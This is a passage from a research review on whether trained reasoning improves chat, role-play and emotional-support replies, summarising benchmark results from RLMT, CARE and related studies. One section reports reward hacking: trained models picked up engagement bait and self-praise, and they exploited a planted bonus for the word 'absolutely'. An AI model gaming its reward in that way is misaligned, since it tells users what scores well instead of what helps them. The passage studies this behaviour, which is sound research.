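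Before training, prompting the model to think lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the thinking model's best result from any round was 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a copy that learned from the same judge and instructions but answered directly. When both had trained for four rounds, the thinking model led by only 2.4 points. It also led on Arena-Hard, by 37.3% to 33.0%.

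Wu and colleagues knew that judges tend to like long replies, so they subtracted a length penalty from the scores before choosing the pairs. Replies then grew little during training. The thoughts became 30% to 61% shorter, depending on the wording of the first prompt, although the team never trained on thought length directly. The models got worse at school arithmetic, probably because only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics.

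In one of the paper's examples, someone asks which dog breed is smallest, and thinking lengthens an answer that was already long enough. The trained model's thoughts contain a draft answer that names the Chihuahua, followed by a note that it "could include some interesting facts or tidbits". The final reply has a headline, a weight range and a remark that exceptional Chihuahuas can reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm) in height", which is taller than the average of 15 to 23 cm given in the draft. The model over-reasoned in both the trace and the reply, and the extra text introduced a mistake. The prompt had asked for a comprehensive and detailed response, so the thinking only partly explains the extra text.

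### Combining two kinds of training

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, developed the idea much further. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), takes its thinking from RLVR and its reward from RLHF. Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the thinking trace and *y* the reply. Each method trains the model to maximise an expected reward:

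- RLHF: the model writes *y* directly from *x*, and the reward is *r*(*x*, *y*), the score from a reward model.
- RLVR: the model writes *c* and then *y*, and the reward is 1 if *y* matches the known answer and 0 if not.
- RLMT: the model writes *c* and then *y*, and the reward is *r*(*x*, *y*).

As in TPO, the reward in RLMT does not depend on the trace, so the objective does not favour short traces. It favours short replies only if the reward model does. When Bhaskar and colleagues used the reward model to score the trace together with the reply, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had been trained on ordinary replies and apparently scored traces unreliably.

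Bhaskar and colleagues first used SFT to teach the model to write a plan and then a reply, with about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and Skywork, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored the replies.

For each thinking model, the team trained a non-thinking counterpart on the same Gemini replies with the plans removed, then on the same prompts with the same reward model. Because the two models have different weights, comparing them can also reveal habits that a model picks up from learning to think, which switching thinking on and off in one finished model would not.

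### Results with and without thinking

The team tested the models on four sets of open-ended requests:

- WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users. A judge follows a checklist for each prompt and compares the reply with one from GPT-4, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- AlpacaEval 2 is the set of everyday instructions with length-controlled win rates.
- Arena-Hard v2 has 500 difficult requests, and its scores control for style.
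- Creative Writing v3 asks for 96 story chapters and scores them from 0 to 100.

Each cell in the table gives the score without thinking first. "No SFT" means the team skipped the Gemini examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which had no chat training.

| Starting model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.0 → 50.4 | 45.6 → 58.7 | 19.9 → 22.9 | 83.6 → 84.3 |
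| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.4 → 46.3 | 41.6 → 50.5 | 16.3 → 20.8 | 72.6 → 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 33.2 → 38.1 | 46.7 → 52.3 | 16.3 → 15.9 | 84.2 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 28.9 → 31.0 | 51.0 → 54.0 | 13.1 → 19.1 | 60.9 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base, no SFT | −4.8 → 7.2 | 29.8 → 34.0 | 4.5 → 5.6 | 47.5 → 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, no SFT | 13.4 → 22.2 | 48.4 → 54.0 | 8.8 → 10.8 | 50.7 → 54.0 |

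Thinking helped all six models on WildBench and AlpacaEval. Bhaskar and colleagues also repeated the six comparisons with DPO and with PPO. Across all 18 comparisons, the average score on the three chat benchmarks was higher with thinking in 17 and tied in the other, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The model that started from the Llama base, however, wrote worse stories with thinking, and its Arena-Hard score dipped slightly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3 on a general knowledge test with thinking and 72.8 without. Both trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were worse than the original model at following the exact instructions in IFEval. The original scored 75.6, the direct version 61.2 and the thinking version 57.1. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a reply has followed such instructions.

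Much of the improvement came from the training itself rather than from thinking. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −7.0 on WildBench and 32.1 on AlpacaEval. Training without thinking raised its WildBench score by 49 points, and thinking added another 8. On AlpacaEval, thinking accounted for about half of the gain. The training method also made a large difference. Applied to the Llama base model after SFT, RLMT averaged 35.4 on the chat benchmarks and TPO averaged 27.0. GRPO without thinking averaged 32.1, which is higher than TPO.

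#### Where the advantage comes from

In the models that started from a base model with SFT, thinking already gave an advantage before reinforcement learning. The thinking versions led on the chat average by 4.4 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen after SFT, and by 3.3 and 3.7 after GRPO. For the Instruct models, the leads grew from 0.9 and 4.0 points before GRPO to 8.2 and 7.4 after it. So copying Gemini's plans could explain the whole advantage in the base models, while the Instruct models evidently learned to use their thoughts better during reinforcement learning.

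Thinking also raised the chat average by more than five points when the team skipped SFT, so SFT alone doesn't explain the benefit. SFT may still have put the direct models at a disadvantage, since they had to imitate Gemini's replies without seeing the plans behind them.

Prompting a chat model to think before it replies, without training it to do so, can make its replies worse. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, to plan before responding, its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 42.0% to 21.8%. TPO's starting model had also done worse when prompted to think. Chat models are trained mostly to answer directly, with little training in how to use a plan.

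The trained models' traces averaged about 260 tokens, whereas mathematics problems often take thousands. Cutting the traces off before 128 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, below the score of the model that was not trained to think. Making the model think for more than 512 tokens raised the average to 37.5, but the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement was on WildBench, for which the paper describes no length correction, so longer replies may account for some of it.

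GPT-4.1-mini compared a model's reasoning traces from before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier traces tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. The later ones more often listed what the user had asked for, grouped related ideas and revised earlier parts of the plan. This kind of planning could plausibly improve an essay outline or a meal plan, but a reply to "thanks" has nothing comparable to plan.

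The choice of reward model and prompts affected the scores more than thinking did. With a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, the chat average was 14.8 with thinking and 8.8 without, compared with 39.0 and 33.1 with a newer version of Skywork. Replacing the WildChat prompts with a random mixture that included many mathematics and jailbreak prompts lowered the thinking model's average from 35.4 to 25.5.

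### Reasoning models trained on mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models that other groups had trained mainly for mathematics and similar problems. The table compares them with the ordinary chat models of the same family and size.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
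| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |

All four scored lower than the chat model on WildBench, and three scored lower on AlpacaEval. Results on the other two benchmarks were mixed. OpenThinker2-7B beat its chat counterpart on everything except WildBench. The models with RLMT after SFT had higher four-benchmark averages than all of these, but they also differed in training prompts, reward and teacher model.

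"Trained on mathematics" is also a loose description of the R1 family. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's own training included ordinary writing data and a later round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the main supervised fine-tuning stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.

#### Changing only the training prompts

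A smaller experiment in the RLMT paper separates the effect of the training subject from the effect of thinking. Bhaskar and colleagues took their two Llama models after SFT, one that thinks and one that doesn't, and trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chat or an equal mixture of the two. In each cell, the score without thinking comes first.

| Reinforcement learning on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
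|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SFT only) | 13.0 → 18.8 | 26.8 → 29.7 | −10.6 → −1.6 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 → 24.7 | 25.3 → 28.5 | −7.4 → −1.8 |
| Both, equally | 21.4 → 24.0 | 36.6 → 39.0 | 28.8 → 33.2 |
| Chat | 18.8 → 19.4 | 46.7 → 52.3 | 33.2 → 38.1 |

Changing the training prompts from mathematics to chat raised WildBench scores by about 40 points, while thinking added about 5 with either set of prompts. Mathematics training barely changed chat scores. This suggests that many reasoning models chat poorly because they have had too little chat training, and that thinking itself gives them a small advantage. However, the reward changed along with the subject, since a program checked the mathematics and a reward model scored the chat.

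Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found an even larger difference. They trained one version of the Qwen2.5-7B base model to think on mathematics and another to think on chat. The mathematics version scored −27.1 on WildBench and 4.4 on AlpacaEval, and the chat version scored 44.7 and 57.2. Bhaskar and colleagues had measured −68.4 and 4.4 for the same base model before training, so the mathematics version's low scores needn't mean that its training did damage.

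But mathematics training can make a model worse at chat after it has learned it. When Cai and colleagues trained models on chat first and mathematics second, Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 57.2% to 46.8%, and Llama's WildBench score fell from 35.6 to −35.0. In the reverse order, Qwen learned less from chat training, reaching only 35.4% on AlpacaEval. Cai and colleagues link this to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training lowered entropy, so the later chat training had less varied sampled replies to learn from.

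In these experiments, the training domain matters far more than thinking does, but the order of training matters too. Adding a long stage of mathematics training to a finished chat model could make its replies worse, even if thinking is useful in conversation.

### Does the gain survive a correction for length?

The Llama base model's thoughts and replies both grew longer during RLMT without SFT. If judges favor longer replies, length alone could explain the higher scores.

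The evidence mostly suggests that thinking does not cause the longer replies. Bhaskar and colleagues counted words in replies to the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts from two models, one trained with thinking and one without, that both started from the Llama base model with SFT. Between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, replies grew by an average of 170 words with thinking and 166 without, so thinking added almost nothing. The more likely cause is the reward model that both versions shared, since ordinary RLHF also lengthened replies in experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

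On the whole, thinking kept its advantage over direct answers after controls for length and style. For this pair, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 5.6 points but lowered the style-controlled Arena-Hard score by 0.4 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained most from thinking, the two scores rose by 13.1 and 3.0 points, but the paper gives no word counts for that pair.

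That doesn't mean readers want the 170 extra words. Two models that write far too much can still get high length-controlled scores. Many WildBench requests call for a detailed reply, and none of these tests measures how many unnecessary words a model uses when answering a simple question.

#### Fifty prompts with human judges

The paper also reports a blind human evaluation of replies to 50 WildBench prompts. People preferred the thinking model's reply to its direct partner's on 31 of them (62%). If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The result supports the model judges' findings but isn't strong enough to establish the thinking model's advantage on its own.

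The third model in the evaluation, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave much shorter replies. Asked about places to visit, it might describe each in six to eight words. Bhaskar and colleagues say this brevity hurt it overall, although raters preferred it on some questions, such as mathematics problems. The rankings only partly support this claim. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lost to the thinking model on 60% of the prompts but beat the direct model on 60%. The team saw no notable difference in length between those two models' replies, so length alone evidently wasn't enough to make raters prefer a reply.

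#### Bullet lists and flattery of the reader's attention

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit quirks of the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for common signs of it in the same pair of models. The table shows how these signs changed from SFT to the end of training.

| Feature of the replies | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
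| Bullet points per reply | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Replies ending in engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Replies that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Engagement bait here means a closing offer such as "Would you like to hear about some ways you can do X?" Self-praise includes openings like "Here is a comprehensive response". The thinking model used fewer new bullet points but more engagement bait and self-praise. Each adds only a sentence or so, but both are tiresome in conversation, and an unneeded offer also pressures the user to reply. Reflection AI had to train Beam to stop asking needless follow-up questions, which is a similar habit.

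The team also planted a flaw, a bonus for any reply that contained the word "absolutely". In this test, the thinking model learned to exploit the flaw sooner. By step 70, 96% of its replies contained the word, compared with 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%.

There is reason for some caution about the main results, because the reward model and the benchmark judges are all language models and may share biases that people don't have. An RLMT model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on WildBench, by 50.4 to 46.2, but lost on Arena-Hard, by 22.9 to 32.1. Training may have improved its scores from these judges more than its usefulness to people.

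### Later experiments and larger models

Another group also found an advantage for thinking. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RLMT's SFT and reinforcement learning data, but with different reward models. Thinking led on both AlpacaEval and WildBench in all 17 versions of the model they report. With an ordinary 8B reward model, the AlpacaEval scores were 33.2 with thinking and 30.1 without, a much smaller gap than the 13 points in the original study. The gap was already 3.7 points after SFT alone, so reinforcement learning didn't widen it. With a reward based on ranking replies instead of scoring them one at a time, the best thinking model scored 41.3 and its non-thinking counterpart scored 34.8.

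Cai and colleagues had less success with the recipe on Llama. Their model scored 35.6 on WildBench but only 15.6 on AlpacaEval. Very long replies could explain these scores, because only AlpacaEval corrects for length, but several other faults could explain them too.

The benefit of thinking seems to depend on how demanding the request is. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suppressed the reasoning trace in Olmo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, and used another model to judge the replies. Quality didn't change on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and fell by only 4% on story prompts. On WildBench, which has harder requests, the score dropped from 4.6 to 1.4. The model wasn't trained to answer without a trace, so this drop probably exaggerates how much thinking helps with hard requests. For the same reason, the unchanged quality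 on Alpaca is stronger evidence that thinking adds little there.

Other attempts to train thinking for open-ended work have brought little or nothing:

- *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B after training on research plans. They performed about equally well, and thinking took more than twice the compute.
- In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward depends on likelihood and not on a preference model. On tasks without checkable answers, the traces shrank to about 10 tokens, never recovered and didn't improve the results.
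- *R2-Write* (2026) reports modest gains from deep reasoning in open-ended writing. The traces of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models it studied seldom checked or revised earlier ideas, although both habits helped the same models in mathematics.

These results fit the ablations in the RLMT study, where the wrong prompts or a poor reward model lowered performance more than thinking could raise it. Training can also improve chat replies while shortening them. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning and needs no correct answers. One version raised Qwen3-4B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.0% to 30.4%, while average length fell by about a fifth. Its gains on WildBench varied with the choice of judge, and no people rated the replies.

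Bhaskar and colleagues lacked the resources to train anything larger than 8 billion parameters. A plan may help a small model more, because a small model is more likely to drop part of a request halfway through a reply. Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, scored almost the same on Arena with and without thinking, but there is no published version that was never trained to think for comparison.

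## Role-play and emotional support

In role-play, a model speaks as a character, such as a film pirate. In emotional support, a user shares a worry and hopes for comfort, a new perspective or practical advice. In both settings, an accurate reply can still fail because it sounds wrong, so if reasoning harms how a model sounds, the harm should show up here.

Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step lowered many of their role-play scores, and models trained on long reasoning traces mostly scored lower than their ordinary counterparts. But models that learned to think about the character's motives or the other person's feelings beat similar models that answered directly. Most of the studies didn't measure reply length, so they are better evidence about quality than about excess length.

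### Six tests of role-play

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, compared 24 models. Seventeen ordinary models answered each prompt directly and then again after reasoning step by step. The other seven were reasoning models, including o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output. The six benchmarks test quite different things:

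- RoleBench puts questions to characters and scores the replies with ROUGE.
- HPD asks for replies as Harry Potter, also scored with ROUGE.
- CharacterEval asks for replies as 77 characters in Chinese, and a reward model scores them on 12 qualities.
- CroSS-MR has multiple-choice questions about why a character did something.
- SocialBench has multiple-choice questions about a character's knowledge, style and social preferences, plus tests of memory for the conversation.
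- InCharacter interviews 32 characters with personality questionnaires.

CharacterEval is the best of these for judging manner, since ROUGE gives a good reply a low score if its wording differs from the reference. When the ordinary models reasoned first, ten did worse on CharacterEval and seven did better, and no score fell by more than 0.22 on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores fell much more on CroSS-MR, where 16 of the 17 models did worse and the median change was a drop of 11.5 points. But 16 of the 17 improved on one of RoleBench's English tests.

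The next table compares the four models trained on R1's output with ordinary chat models of the same family and size. The chat model's score comes first.

| Pair | CharacterEval | CroSS-MR | SocialBench, English role style | RoleBench, one English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.89 → 2.38 | 56.6 → 45.2 | 81.5 → 68.0 | 15.3 → 18.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.08 → 2.70 | 59.1 → 47.0 | 83.2 → 78.0 | 23.1 → 19.8 |
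| Qwen 32B | 2.96 → 2.69 | 61.8 → 50.1 | 87.4 → 61.2 | 22.3 → 16.4 |
| Llama 70B | 2.90 → 2.63 | 65.2 → 51.9 | 63.7 → 87.8 | 15.6 → 17.7 |

All four reasoning models did worse on CharacterEval and CroSS-MR than the chat models they were compared with. But only the 70B model was built from the same chat model it was compared with. DeepSeek built the other three from base models with no chat training, which could account for part of their losses. The 70B model also did better than its chat model on all five of SocialBench's English tests.

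Some of the scores are hard to believe. On English questions about a character's knowledge, R1 got 47% right, while the 70B model trained on its output got 97%. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the same questions fell from 83% to 46% when it reasoned first. The scoring program may have been unable to read the format of some answers, which would explain these scores better than poor role-playing would. The tables also seem to contain copying errors, since five Qwen models each have the same score, to two decimal places, on the Chinese and English memory tests, even though the tests have different numbers of questions.

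Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less suitable for role-play. This is probably true of the smaller models trained on R1's output. The evidence about R1 itself is too odd to support a strong conclusion, and another reasoning model, o1-mini, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on CharacterEval (2.56 to 2.52).

### Distraction and formal style

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations for why reasoning hurts role-play. The first, attention diversion, is that a model must reason while playing a role, so it pays less attention to the role. The second, linguistic style drift, is that reasoning text tends to be structured and formal, and this style carries over into a reply that should be vivid and in character.

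Both explanations come from the researchers' reading of 50 cases per benchmark in which one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did worse after reasoning. They report no matching check of the cases in which it did better, so the same distraction and formality might be just as common there. The experiments suggest these causes but don't test them, which the researchers could have done by changing the style of the reasoning or reminding the model of its role partway through.

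Style drift can't explain the drop on CroSS-MR, because models only have to pick an option on that test and their style doesn't affect the score. It is a better explanation for the drop on CharacterEval. In all four pairs in the table, the largest loss was in behavior, which covers the gestures and expressions that a reply describes. That score fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points, while accuracy about the character fell by 0.3 or less. The reasoning models apparently remained mostly accurate about their characters but did less to act like them.

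The paper's opening example shows little drift. Someone tells Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. GPT-4 Turbo's reply without step-by-step reasoning says it is "temporarily misplaced", while o1-mini's reply expresses worry for "the soul foolish enough to filch the Pearl, savvy?" Feng and colleagues prefer the first, but the second is still informal. The direct reply has 13 words, the one after step-by-step reasoning has 19, and o1-mini's has 20. The study doesn't report reply lengths, so these counts come from this example alone.

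### Thinking as the character

If a model loses the character by reasoning about the task from outside the role, it might do better to reason as the character. In *Thinking in Character*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in two stages with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

In the first, a larger reasoning model used a first-person template to write traces and replies for a collection of role-play prompts. The template begins with "I am" and the character's name, then has the character say what it feels, recall relevant experience, consider its goals and plan a response. The small model learned to imitate these traces and replies through SFT.

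The second stage fitted the style of thinking to the scene. The researchers sorted scenes into ones that call for analysis and ones that call for vivid interaction, and had the larger model think in a factual style and in a style closer to the character. For each scene *x*, this gave a matched response *y*⁺, such as factual thinking for an analytical scene, and a mismatched one, *y*⁻. Training then reduced

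*L* = −log σ[ π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − π(*y*⁻ | *x*) ]

where π is the small model's score for a response and σ is the logistic function. The loss gets smaller as the model comes to favor the matched response.

The table shows average scores on CharacterBench and SocialBench. CharacterBench uses a judge model trained on human ratings to score replies from 1 to 5.

| Version of the 8B model | CharacterBench | Human-likeness | Engagement | SocialBench |
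|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies alone | 3.19 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 57.2 |
| Trained on ordinary traces | 3.57 | 2.68 | 2.84 | 61.1 |
| Same model, thinking skipped | 3.49 | 2.61 | 2.83 | 59.2 |
| Same model, thinking forced to continue | 3.05 | 2.14 | 2.62 | 61.5 |
| Role-aware, both stages | 3.69 | 2.78 | 2.93 | 65.4 |
| Role-aware, without the style stage | 3.60 | 2.76 | 3.01 | – |
| Role-aware, without the role stage | 3.49 | 2.30 | 2.22 | – |

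Role-aware thinking had the best average on both benchmarks. On CharacterBench, it added only 0.12 points to the 0.38 gained from ordinary traces. On SocialBench, the two gains were about equal, at 4.3 and 3.9 points. The gains from ordinary traces are some evidence against the idea that normal reasoning is bad for role-play. When the model skipped its thinking, it kept most of its gain on CharacterBench and about half on SocialBench. Much of the benefit must therefore come from training, perhaps because the small model was copying a stronger model's replies as well as its traces.

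When the researchers forced the model to keep reasoning by replacing the end of its trace with words like "wait", its performance on CharacterBench dropped sharply. Its score for remembering earlier parts of the conversation fell from 3.81 to 2.59, while its multiple-choice average on SocialBench hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that over-reasoning in the trace can spoil a reply, though models aren't normally forced to continue after they have finished reasoning.

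Long-windedness alone doesn't seem to be the problem. GPT-4o rated the role-aware reasoning traces as the least concise, at 1.81 out of 5, compared with 2.06 for ordinary traces and 1.86 for forced ones, but as the most relevant to the role. Without the role stage, relevance fell from 3.83 to 3.61 and the replies became the least engaging of those compared.

These ablations test the two explanations better than the original study did, because they change what the model thinks about and measure the replies. But the differences between the role-aware versions are small and come from one model, with no repeated runs reported. Tang and colleagues report neither reply lengths nor new human ratings of the replies. Later projects kept the basic idea. *Character-R1* (2026) trains role-aware reasoning with GRPO and verifiable rewards, and *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded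 Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) has the model consider the interaction, then the psychology, then the logic of its response.

### Four steps before a supportive reply

Researchers on emotional support have given the trace a fixed structure. In *CARE* (2025), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to write four things before each reply:

- Context: what has happened to the person.
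- Cognition: how the person interprets it, for example "I am not competent enough".
- Emotion: what the person feels as a result.
- Support plan: which strategy to use, such as reassurance, a question or a suggestion.

The training data were conversations from ESConv, in which trained crowdworkers supported people with everyday problems. Each supporter's reply is labeled with its strategy. The team used DeepSeek-R1 to generate a reasoning chain to fit each reply, and discarded any chain whose plan didn't match the label. They used the remaining 8,186 chains for SFT and the other 4,573 replies as prompts for GRPO.

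The reward in that last stage was 1 if the output had the right format, included all four steps in order and chose the same strategy as the human supporter, and 0 otherwise. The wording of the reply didn't affect the reward, whereas RLMT rewards only the reply. *PEER* (2025) rewards both the reasoning and the reply.

Much of the same team then dropped the assumption that a reply uses only one strategy. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), Zhu, Dou and colleagues report that about 18% of supporters' turns in ESConv combine two or more strategies, such as sharing an experience, offering reassurance and then asking a question. They trained one model to write all the parts of a reply at once and another to write one part at a time, deciding after each whether to stop. Each cell below gives the result without the chain, with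 it, and with it plus reinforcement learning.

| Model | Human's strategy matched, % | ROUGE-L | Average length difference from the human reply | Simulated conversations resolved, of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE* | 26.4 → 28.6 → 30.3 | 15.4 → 16.7 → 16.8 | not reported | not tested |
| All at once | 23.6 → 29.7 → 30.0 | 18.3 → 20.1 → 20.7 | 12.5 → 12.4 → 12.4 | 23 → 42 → 45 |
| One part at a time | 25.0 → 29.6 → 33.5 | 19.3 → 20.2 → 20.4 | 12.7 → 12.3 → 12.1 | 21 → 34 → 52 |

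The chain improved quality on every measure but hardly changed how much replies differed in length from the human ones. The length measure doesn't show whether replies were too long or too short. GPT-5's replies, which the researchers obtained by prompting alone, differed by 32 on average. ESConv messages average about 19 words, and a reply can't be too short by more than the length of its reference, so GPT-5's replies must mostly have been too long. DeepSeek-R1's average difference was 14.1, close to the 13.7 of Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, so reasoning models don't all write long supportive replies.

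The counts of resolved conversations should be interpreted with caution. GPT-5 played the person in distress and also judged after each turn whether the problem was solved, with a limit of ten turns. As supporters, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B resolved none of the 130 conversations. In one of R1's failed conversations, the simulated person thanks it, feels calmer and is "cautiously hopeful" about a quarrel between two friends. The judge recorded that the person felt better but did not count the conversation as resolved, though many real people would be content with that result.

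#### What the annotators preferred

Three human annotators with PhD-level expertise in psychology also compared *CARE* with a model trained on the same conversations without the chain. *CARE* won 84% of the comparisons across 100 test cases. This is among the best evidence that the right kind of thinking improves a supportive reply, but without the reply lengths we can't tell whether the annotators just preferred longer replies. In the paper's one printed example, *CARE*'s reply had 38 words and the other model's had 17.

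In that example, someone who has lost a job feels like an outcast, and *CARE*'s reply matches the human reference almost word for word, including the phrase "would have spoke up". Zhu and colleagues criticize the reference for playing down the person's concern but praise *CARE*'s version for challenging a distorted belief. The match may be a mistake in the figure, or the conversation may have been in the model's training data.

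In the 2026 study, three annotators ranked whole conversations from 50 simulated cases from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The model that wrote everything at once had an average overall rank of 1.66, compared with 2.00 for the model that wrote one part at a time and 2.34 for a model limited to one strategy. Only the first two used the reasoning chain and were trained with reinforcement learning, so these rankings don't isolate the effect of reasoning. GPT-5 ranked the top two in the opposite order.

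### What the models were thinking about

In the role-play failures, the models reasoned about how to complete a task, whereas the successful traces dealt with what a character wants or what a worried person believes and feels, and ended in a plan for the reply. The support traces were also short. The 2026 study limited the teacher models to one sentence of at most 25 words for each of the first three steps, which leaves little room for the loops of self-doubt that are common in reasoning about mathematics problems.

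The subject of the thinking may not explain all of the difference, because the successful models had also been trained to use their traces, whereas most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested had only a prompt. In the study by Tang and colleagues, where both kinds of model had training, changing the content of the traces helped less than training on traces at all on CharacterBench, and about as much on SocialBench. The order of the steps may not matter much either. When Zhu and colleagues removed any one of *CARE*'s four steps, it still matched the human's strategy about 30% of the time, compared with 26% when they removed all four.

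In *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used prompts without any extra training. Four annotators rated supportive replies from three models. Reasoning about emotions before replying raised satisfaction from 2.60 to 2.83 for an 8B Llama model, but only from 3.00 to 3.03 for the 70B version and from 3.50 to 3.53 for GPT-4o. Scores rose further, to 3.08, 3.41 and 3.82 respectively, when the models tagged each sentence with an emotion or strategy before writing it. So a model can reason about emotions without extra training and without harming its replies, though the benefit for the larger models was negligible. Judging by their decimals, the scores seem to be averages over only about ten items, so even the bigger differences are uncertain.

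The tags also made replies longer. In a separate test of casual conversation, average length rose from 46 to 67, and conversations lasted 4.6 rounds instead of 3.5. Gu and colleagues treat this as a sign of better conversation. That may be right, but a language model simulated the other speaker, and nobody rated whether the longer replies were too long.

Thinking may also change the kind of help a model gives. In *RLVER* (2025), a model trained with thinking mainly got better at recognizing the real issue and responding to deeper feelings, while one trained without it got better at suggesting practical steps. Someone deciding what to tell their landlord might prefer the model trained without thinking.

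### Human ratings of finished models

No published study appears to compare human ratings of a finished model in supportive or casual conversation with its ordinary thinking mode on and off. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close by including both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

*HEART* (2026) compares replies from people and 16 models to the same 300 support conversations. Human judges preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Reasoning models had no clear advantage over other models. The reasoning models GPT-5 and o3 scored 1612 and 1588 on an Elo-style scale, well above GPT-4o at 1496. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, scored 1478, below the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 1539.

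The paper describes both human and model judges but doesn't make clear how much this ranking depends on human votes. It adjusts for length when comparing the judges' stated reasons but not in the ranking, and it doesn't report the lengths of replies. Hippocratic AI, one of the organizations behind the paper, also makes the second-ranked model.

For *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had 50 people discuss a real personal problem with five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. The participants rated each conversation after at least ten turns. The paper uses these ratings only to check an automatic judge and gives no averages for each model, so readers can't use them to compare the models.

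The automatic scores favor reasoning models. With simulated users, R1 scored 3.90 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 3.50, while QwQ-32B scored 3.89 and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.46. The reasoning model in each pair was also rated less repetitive. Not all reasoning models did well, though; o3-mini scored 2.97. The judge, Qwen3-235B, gave itself the highest score, and its ratings correlated only moderately with those of the human participants (0.41 to 0.61, depending on the quality). Ye and colleagues don't report reply lengths, so we can't tell from the low repetition whether the replies were short.

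## Long replies in conversations of several turns

In a single exchange, a needlessly long reply mostly wastes the reader's time, as with replies to the vague messages in YapBench. In a longer conversation, it can also cause mistakes later. When a request leaves out details, the model has to ask for them or guess, and a long reply can contain many guesses. Those guesses stay in the prompt for later turns, along with what the user said.

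In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how much paint a bedroom needs. Without asking which walls need painting or how big they are, the model assumes a room of 3 by 4 metres with 2.5-metre ceilings. It subtracts 4 square metres for a door and a window, allows for two coats, and recommends 6.2 litres, with a shopping list. The user then mentions that the ceilings are 3 metres high, and the model raises its figure to 7.6 litres. In a third message, the user explains that only the wall behind the bed needs painting, and that it is 4 metres wide. That wall has an area of 12 square metres, so two coats take 2.4 litres. But the model again subtracts 4 square metres for a door and window that the user never mentioned, and recommends 1.6 litres, which runs out a third of the way through the second coat.

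Experiments show that models do much worse when a request arrives in pieces, probably in part because of their own earlier answers. There is weaker evidence that the length of those answers is the cause.

### Tasks split into pieces

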